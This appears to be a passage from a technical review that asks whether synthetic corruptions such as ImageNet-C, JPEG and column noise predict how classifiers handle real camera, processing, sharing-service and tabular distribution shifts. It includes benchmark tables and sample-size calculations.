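| Further training | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and mirroring only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| With simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| With colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
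| With photographs from the test room | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| With all of these | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 6 points, but accuracy on the new photographs fell slightly. That decline could be chance, because all the test photographs show the same 1,000 pictures. Training on photographs from the test room raised accuracy by 6.2 points on the new photographs but only 0.8 points on ImageNet-C.

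Another comparison by Baek and colleagues seems to contradict this. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% on the new photographs, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary one. But they list the better network as pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet, which could explain the gain. The first experiment changes only the further training, so it is better evidence about DeepAugment and AugMix. However, that training used a very small set of pictures, and longer training might have helped more.

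With the simplest training, accuracy fell by an average of 34.8 points on ImageNet-C and 36.2 points on the new photographs. These losses are close only by coincidence, because each average depends on which corruption levels or camera settings the researchers included. With the lights on, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 79.0% of photographs correctly at the best manual settings and 4.5% at the worst. Image brightness is roughly proportional to ISO times exposure time, divided by the square of the aperture number. By this rule, the brightest setting in the test set gives about 160,000 times the signal of the darkest, so some photographs show almost nothing.

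Automatic exposure is closer to what most users would choose. With this setting, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 32.2%, well below its average over the manual settings. ResNet-152 scored 41.1% and EfficientNet-B0 scored 51.4%, although their accuracies on the original pictures were almost the same (87.6% and 88.1%). Because models with similar accuracy on clean images can differ this much when real image quality changes, it is worth testing them for such changes, even if ImageNet-C is not the right test for this camera.

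Unlike a glowing screen, real objects reflect the light in the room, so *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a second version, ImageNet-ES Diverse. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), this version uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting and has 192,000 test photographs. Prints are flat, so neither version tests how light falls on solid objects.

### Camera processing and real noise

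Adding a corruption to a finished photograph may produce an image that no camera could have taken. Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) argue in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* that tests should start from raw sensor data instead. They recorded raw microscope images of blood cells and raw drone images of cars, then processed each image in 12 ways, combining three methods of demosaicing, two of sharpening and two of noise removal. All 12 versions show the same scene. The design is close to ideal, although it leaves out changes in the sensor, lens and lighting.

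They trained one network on each version and tested it on all 12. They also tested it on corruptions at ImageNet-C's level 3, leaving out those unrelated to processing, such as fog. The cell networks named the type of white blood cell. The car networks marked the pixels that belonged to cars, and their score is the overlap with the correct pixels, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Same processing as in training | Other processing | Corruptions, level 3 |
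|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, accuracy | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Cars, overlap | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Level 3 corruptions lowered accuracy on cell images by 27 points, while real changes in processing lowered it by an average of 2. That is a large overestimate, but nobody had chosen level 3 to match these changes, and a milder level might have matched the average drop. The average would still have hidden a much larger drop from one of the 12 versions.

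The rankings did not match either. The three networks that did best across the processing methods and the three that did best under the corruptions had no network in common for cells and one in common for cars. Two unrelated rankings of 12 networks would share no top-three network 38% of the time and exactly one 49% of the time, so these results are what we would expect if the corruption scores contained no information. However, processing hardly affected most of the cell networks, so their order may have been largely due to chance, in which case no test could have predicted it.

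Oala and colleagues also searched for the processing settings that reduced accuracy the most. In one comparison, changing the amount of blur altered the pixels almost twice as much as changing the black level (the constant a camera subtracts so that black is recorded as zero), but the loss of accuracy was about a third smaller. As with noise and JPEG compression matched by PSNR, the size of the pixel error did not determine how much accuracy fell.

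Most evidence on real noise comes from tests of programs that remove it. Plötz and Roth showed in 2017 that programs developed on artificial Gaussian noise lost their advantage on real photographs, so Gaussian noise is a poor substitute for camera noise when the task is to recover every pixel. This is weaker evidence about classifiers, which need only enough information to choose a label and can do well without an exact model of the noise. The result also matters if a service removes noise before classifying images, because the classifier then receives the noise-removal program's output.

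ImageNet-ES could provide a more direct test. At the same aperture, three of its camera settings give images whose brightness differs by less than a factor of four: ISO 250 with a 1/4-second exposure, ISO 2,000 with a 1/60-second exposure, and ISO 16,000 with a 1/1,000-second exposure. The third setting captures 1/250 as much light as the first, so its images are much noisier. After correcting the difference in brightness, a researcher could compare each model's loss across these settings with its loss under Gaussian noise.

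### Images sent through real services

Sharing services are easier to study than cameras, because a tester can upload labelled images and download the results. Most studies that do this concern AI-generated images.

Dell'Anna and colleagues compared images before and after sharing them on three services, and found an average PSNR of 36.2 decibels for Facebook, 37.1 for Telegram and 39.3 for X. Zhang and colleagues measured a PSNR of 29.0 decibels for ImageNet-C's mildest JPEG level. The typical pixel error on the real services was therefore less than half as large, although the two studies used different images.

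Resizing may matter more than compression. Facebook shrank images to a width of 720 pixels, X to a width of 1,200 and Telegram to a height of 800. X left images of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide would lose about 97% of its pixels on Facebook. This hardly affects a classifier that shrinks the whole photograph to 224 pixels, but it could make one that relies on small details, such as a mark on a leaf or a crack in a part, much less accurate. A test that applies only JPEG compression leaves out format conversion, resizing and enhancement, which *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) describes as the other typical stages in these services.

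*DNA* (2026) reports one of the few direct comparisons between simulated compression and real services. Its program, also called DNA, identifies which model generated an image. A second version, DNA-R, adds a step for compressed images that the researchers had tuned on 100 images at JPEG quality 75. The table gives the share of images that each version traced correctly:

| Test images | DNA | DNA-R |
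|---|---|---|
| Simulated JPEG, quality 75 | 9% | 75% |
| Facebook | 55% | 84% |
| Telegram | 20% | 92% |
| WeChat | 6% | 55% |

The simulated test correctly favoured DNA-R, which did better on all three services, but it predicted the size of the accuracy loss poorly. It made DNA look almost useless, which was true on WeChat but not on Facebook. It underestimated DNA-R's accuracy on two services and overestimated it on the third. DNA did better on Facebook than on Telegram, but the reverse was true for DNA-R. If accuracy falls steadily as compression gets stronger, no choice of JPEG quality for each service could reproduce that pattern.

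The researchers describe these trials as exploratory, and their program is unusually sensitive to compression. By contrast, Ehrlich and colleagues' results suggest that Facebook, Telegram and X compress images too mildly to matter much for everyday objects.

People also forward images from one service to another. For *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), researchers sent 20,000 images through eight services, including WhatsApp and Instagram. Each image went through two to six rounds, averaging about four. They also printed or displayed the images and captured them again. These tests are more realistic than a single round of JPEG compression for images that spread widely, but too harsh for an app whose users upload photographs directly from their phones.

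### When the ranking or the loss is right

| Real change | Did the corruption score rank models correctly? | Did it give the right size of loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred photographs from Flickr | Yes, for large differences | Not measurable |
| Older Street View camera | No | Real loss was very small |
| Flawed photographs by blind people | Partly | No, most of the loss had other causes |
| Camera settings in ImageNet-ES | No, for DeepAugment and AugMix | Yes, by coincidence |
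| Different processing of raw data | No | No, far too large |
| Sharing services, two versions of DNA | Yes | Mostly not |

The rankings were right when the corruption resembled the real flaw and the models responded to it very differently, as with blur and with the two versions of DNA. They were wrong when the real change was unlike the corruption. For example, much of the variation in ImageNet-ES comes from exposure, which few of ImageNet-C's corruptions resemble. They were also wrong when the real change was so mild that the models hardly differed.

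None of these studies matched the strength of the corruption to the real change in image quality before comparing accuracy losses, so it is not surprising that the corruptions predicted the size of the real loss poorly. These results are evidence against using a benchmark's preset levels to predict accuracy losses, but they don't show that a matched corruption would also fail.

### How to check a corruption test locally

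A tester can carry out a small version of the ideal experiment for a particular camera or service.

1. **Collect real degraded images.** For a sharing service, send labelled test images through it and download them, so that the old labels still apply. The researchers behind *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) did this with Facebook albums, a Telegram channel and WeChat's File Transfer Assistant. In WeChat they pasted the images in and avoided the "File" and "Original" modes. The tester should use whichever mode the real users do. For a new camera, photograph the same labelled objects with the old and new cameras.
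2. **Set half of the images aside.** Use one half to fit the corruption and the other to check it.
3. **Find out where the damage arises.** *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* distinguishes four sources: the surroundings, the sensor and lens, the processing or compression, and the transfer of the image. Similar-looking blur can come from poor focus, movement or noise removal, and a classifier that copes with one may fail on another.
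4. **Fit the strength.** Use the service's quantisation tables and resizing for JPEG, and repeated photographs for noise. For other flaws, *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, provides a useful model. Its developers chose image statistics that distinguish real rain or snow from clear weather. They then required each level of artificial weather to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values.
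5. **Compare the accuracies.** Run several classifiers on the good, really degraded and artificially degraded copies of the images set aside, then compare the rankings and the losses. The developers of *CrowdCC* note that matching image statistics does not show that rankings will carry over, so this step is essential.

The number of images needed depends mainly on how small a difference matters. Suppose the corruption test puts classifier A 4 points ahead of classifier B, and exactly one of them is right on 16% of images. Let p be the share of images that only A gets right, q the share that only B gets right, and d the lead, p − q. For an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

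$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p+q-d^2)}{d^2}$$

images. If the real lead is also 4 points, p is 10%, q is 6% and n is about 780. But in the two studies of blur, real gains were only about a third to two-fifths of the artificial ones. If the real lead is 2 points, p is 9%, q is 7% and n rises to about 3,100. A tester who can label only a few hundred images can detect large differences between classifiers but not small ones.

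Measuring the loss in accuracy takes fewer images, especially if the good and degraded copies show the same scenes. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, with 13% of the images going from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. With good and degraded copies of 780 images, the 95% margin of error on the loss is 2.7 points, compared with 4.3 points for 780 good images and 780 degraded images of different scenes.

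The same method also tests whether the corruption has the right strength. If a classifier is right on only one of the two copies, real or artificial, for 12% of the 780 images, and its accuracy on the two sets is about equal, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of 2.4 points. That is easily small enough to detect an error as large as the one in Oala and colleagues' cell experiment.

These calculations assume independent images. Several photographs of one object add less information than the same number of photographs of different objects. With five photographs of each object and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the tester needs three times as many photographs, which raises the total from 780 to 2,340 and requires 468 objects.

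Two unrelated tests will rank three classifiers in the same order one time in six, so agreement on three is weak evidence that the score predicts accuracy. With five classifiers, this happens only once in 120 times. The classifiers should include some with similar clean accuracy, so that the rankings don't just reflect differences in clean accuracy.

If both the rankings and the losses match, the tester can use the fitted corruption to screen new classifiers for the same camera or service. If only the rankings match, the corruption can help the tester choose a classifier, but the tester should estimate its accuracy from the real images. If only the losses match, the tester can use the corruption to estimate roughly how much accuracy a typical classifier will lose, but not to choose between classifiers. If neither matches, the tester should use the real images for both purposes. Dell'Anna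 and colleagues note that social networks often update their image processing, so the tester needs to repeat a check on one of them from time to time.

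## Does noise on table columns resemble real tabular shifts?

Adding independent noise to each column imitates imprecise measurement and some data-entry errors fairly well, but it is a poor substitute for data from a new hospital, region or year. Such a move usually brings in different people, and people with the same recorded values may have different outcomes in the new setting. Two benchmarks from 2023, TableShift and WhyShift, measure how much accuracy drops under these changes.

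### Fifteen real shifts

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 tasks with yes-or-no answers from public data. In each task they set one group aside, trained on the rest, and tested on unseen rows from both. The table shows how much accuracy a well-tuned boosted-tree model lost on the group set aside:

| Prediction | What differs in the new group | Accuracy lost (points) |
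|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan (HELOC) | Outside estimate of credit risk | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Disability | 14.5 |
| Low degree completion at a college | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Insurance type | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
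| High blood lead in a child | Household poverty | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| High blood pressure | Body-mass category | 4.4 |
| Long stay in intensive care | Insurance type | 3.4 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Unemployment | Education | 1.3 |
| Income above $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

The loss on the voting task has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it could be chance.

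Across all the tasks and 19 training methods, accuracy before the shift correlated at 0.81 with accuracy after it. Part of that correlation must come from the tasks, since an easy task tends to be easy in both groups. No method consistently beat ordinary boosted trees. The methods designed for robustness narrowed the accuracy gap between the groups mainly by doing worse on the original group.

The loss also tracked the change in class proportions, with a correlation of about 0.7. The four tasks at the top of the table are the ones where the proportions changed most. Accuracy before the shift and the change in proportions together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each task has only one change in proportions, which leaves just 15 independent cases. The result is still a serious problem for the noise test, which never changes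 the class proportions.

In the lead task, for example, the group set aside is children from households with incomes of at most 1.3 times the poverty line. Kim and colleagues tested a neural network, logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees, and each evidently gave all these children the same label, which was right for about 92% of them. If Gardner and colleagues' tree model did the same, its loss of 5.1 points means that the label was right for about 97% of the better-off children. The classifier would be equally useless in both groups. The whole loss would come from high lead levels being more common among the poorer children, and a noise test would show no loss.

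### Splitting the loss into two parts

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built WhyShift to find out why accuracy falls. They used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) that separates changes in the features from changes in the relation between features and label.

Let P be the old data and Q the new, and let R(x) be the trained classifier's error rate on rows with features x. The method compares P and Q on a shared population S, which gives most weight to rows that are common in both:

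$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The total rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{features}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{features}}$$

The first term is the drop in performance from seeing more of the hard rows that training covered. The middle term holds the features fixed, so it isolates the effect of the changed relation between features and labels. The last term is the drop from rows that were rare or absent in training.

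Here is an invented example with one feature, type of employment:

| | Old region | New region | Shared population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of employees | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of self-employed | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Error on employees | 10% | 20% | |
| Error on self-employed | 20% | 30% | |
| Average error | 12% | 28% | 15% at old rates, 25% at new rates |

Error rises by 16 points. The first term is 15 − 12 = 3, the middle term is 25 − 15 = 10, and the last is 28 − 25 = 3. The changed relation therefore accounts for 10 of the 16 points, or 62.5%.

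Liu and colleagues applied this to 169 pairs of old and new populations, using boosted trees. Among the pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy, the changed relation caused over half of the loss in 87.2% of cases (their introduction gives 80%). They chose seven pairs to show the range. The last column shows how much of the variation in new accuracy a straight line based on old accuracy explained, across many models and settings:

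| Task | Change | Accuracy lost | Share due to changed relation | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
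| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Accuracy on the original data predicted accuracy on the new data well when the features changed, but poorly when their relation to the label changed. A change of year may also be milder than a change of place, though this rests on one example. Of the 169 pairs, 150 come from three census tasks, each with a single starting state, so the 87.2% figure may not hold for hospital or bank data. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), a later version of the study, covers eight datasets and 45 methods. Changed relations were again the most common kind of shift, and robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones.

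Missing columns are the likely cause. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts tables with images, where people label similar pictures the same way everywhere. A table leaves out much of what determines the outcome, and the missing part can differ between places. In the Puerto Rico example, Liu and colleagues added an English proficiency column from the census, and the loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column made no significant difference for a move from California to South Dakota.

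Class proportions depend on both the features and the relation between features and label, so a change in that relation often changes the proportions too. In the income data, 41% of people in California earned over $50,000, compared with 11% in Puerto Rico. The two benchmarks' results may therefore be compatible, although one set points to class proportions as the cause and the other to the relation.

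Gardner and colleagues suggest, as an exploratory finding, that changes in the features may explain most of what class proportions do not. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the features and changes in the model's predictions. This evidence is weak because a fixed model's predictions can change only if its inputs do, regardless of what happens to the labels.

### How noise changes the relation

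Noise also changes the relation between the recorded features and the label, so the decomposition would blame a changed relation for much of the loss in a noise test. But noise can change it in only one way. If X is the true value and Z the noisy one, then

$$P(Y=1\mid Z=z)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(Y=1\mid X)\,\big|\,Z=z\big]$$

Adding noise to a column makes the risk at each recorded value an average of the original risks at the true values that could have produced it. This reduces the differences in risk between rows but doesn't change the overall rate, so noise can't reproduce a shift like the one from California's 41% to Puerto Rico's 11%.

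The earlier threshold example, where the label is 1 when a standard normal feature is above zero, shows why this matters. Suppose that in a new region the label is 1 only above 0.5. The old classifier then makes errors on 19% of rows. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.69 produces the same error rate, but almost everything else differs:

| | Noise | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Rows with label 1 | 50% | 31% |
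| Old classifier's error rate | 19% | 19% |
| Wrong answers that are false alarms | Half | All |
| Lowest possible error rate | 19% | 0% |

The only remedy for the noise is more precise measurement. In the new region, a few labelled rows would show that the threshold has moved, and moving the classifier's threshold to match would remove every error. A tester who chose a noise level to match the expected loss would get the size of the loss right but wrongly conclude that the remedy is more precise measurement.

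### Tabular foundation models and missing columns

Earlier results on tabular foundation models mostly concerned irrelevant columns and wrong labels. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on three TableShift tasks: HELOC, voting and childhood lead. They used the models without tuning and measured ROC-AUC on the original and new groups. The gaps ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 and were largest for childhood lead and smallest for voting. Two of the nine models required too much computation to run on the voting task.

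Loza and colleagues conclude that every model gets worse under a real shift, but a few models in their results did slightly better. The HELOC result is especially uncertain. The test set for the original group has only 278 rows, which gives ROC-AUC a standard error of about 0.03 even with balanced classes. All the models were tested on the same rows, so an unusually easy sample could create a gap for all of them.

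These smaller gaps can't be compared directly with the 22.6 points of accuracy that boosted trees lost on HELOC, because ROC-AUC measures only how well a model ranks rows within one group. A badly placed threshold doesn't affect it, and neither does a change in class proportions alone. A lender that uses a fixed threshold could therefore lose far more accuracy than the drop in ROC-AUC suggests.

Among the study's models, those pretrained on real tables scored highest on the new groups, but their average gap was 0.019, compared with 0.012 for those pretrained on synthetic tables. This comparison is shaky because the paper counts Google's TabFM among the models pretrained on real data but also describes its training data as synthetic. The study also includes no tree-based models, so it can't show whether foundation models handle real shifts better than trees do.

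A new site may also lack some columns altogether. *TabFSBench* (2025) tests models as more of a table's columns become unavailable. In one set of results, the average change in performance was −0.309 with 93% of the columns affected and −0.351 with all of them affected. One model's score barely changed, even at 100%. With no columns left, nothing distinguishes one row from another, so that model, like the lead classifier, can't have been getting much from the columns.

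### The missing comparison

None of the tabular studies discussed here correlates robustness to noise with robustness to real shifts across a set of models, as Taori and colleagues did for images. Kim and colleagues come closest, since they tested on both noise and real shifts. But they added the noise to test sets that had already shifted, so their noise scores mix the two effects, and they used the noise mainly to compare ways of adjusting one network. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues list noise robustness and transfer between institutions as separate properties of a clinical model, which seems right, but they infer the scores from each model's documented design and leave measurement to future work.

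The missing study would be fairly cheap, because TableShift's data and code are public and most tabular models train quickly. It would need:

- At least 30 models, including linear models, trees, neural networks and foundation models, with any model that gives every row the same label left out.
- Noise at several strengths on test rows from the original group only, with a separate test for categories.
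- Effective robustness, not plain accuracy, for both the noise and the real shift.
- A separate correlation for each task, since pooling the tasks would mostly measure how hard they are.
- A split of each real loss into features and relation.

Thirty models would give only a rough estimate of the correlation for any one task. A measured correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.66, so the pattern across tasks would matter more than any single figure. Based on the mathematics, I expect a weak correlation where the relation changes, but this would need to be confirmed by measurement.

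### Where noise fits

Noise is a good test when the real change is an error in the recorded values. For example, some organisations add random noise to personal data before sharing it, to protect privacy. If they publish the noise distribution, the tester can draw from it and reproduce the real change almost exactly.

Rounding to the nearest $10,000 adds an error of up to $5,000 either way, which is close to uniform noise with a standard deviation of about $2,900. But the tester can simulate this more accurately by just rounding the column.

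Random variation between sensor readings is ordinary noise, but drift moves all of a sensor's readings in the same direction. To simulate drift in a column recorded by one sensor, the tester should add the same constant to every value. If the rows come from hundreds of sensors that have drifted by different amounts, the offsets look much like independent noise.

For other changes, several tests are worth running beside noise. The cheapest needs no new predictions. If a classifier correctly labels 60% of positive rows and 90% of negative ones, and those rates stay the same, its accuracy when a share π of rows is positive is

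$$0.6\,\pi+0.9\,(1-\pi)$$

That gives 75% with equal classes and 68.4% when 72% of the rows are positive. *TAFFY* (2026), which simulates shifts by redrawing rows with unequal weights, treats a move from 50% to 72% positive rows as mild.

Resampling rows by age, income or another feature tests how a classifier handles a different mix of people. In WhyShift's constructed example, the older group made up 20% of the old data and 80% of the new, and accuracy fell by 11.2 points even though the relation between features and labels stayed the same. The tester can also remove one column at a time, as in the Jenga example.

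None of these tests can reveal a relation that differs in the new place. To look for one, the tester needs data from real groups. If the existing data cover several hospitals, regions or years, the tester can leave each one out of training in turn and test on it. The spread of the losses gives a rough idea of how large the loss might be at a new hospital, provided it resembles the others.

Once the new place is known, labelled rows from it are better than any simulation. With 250 random rows and an accuracy of about 75%, the margin of error is 5.4 points, which is small enough to detect a loss like the one in Puerto Rico. The same rows can also help repair the model. Liu and colleagues found that 250 extra training rows helped more when they came from the people for whom the relation had changed most. These were mainly college-educated women working full-time in fields such as business, law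 and education.
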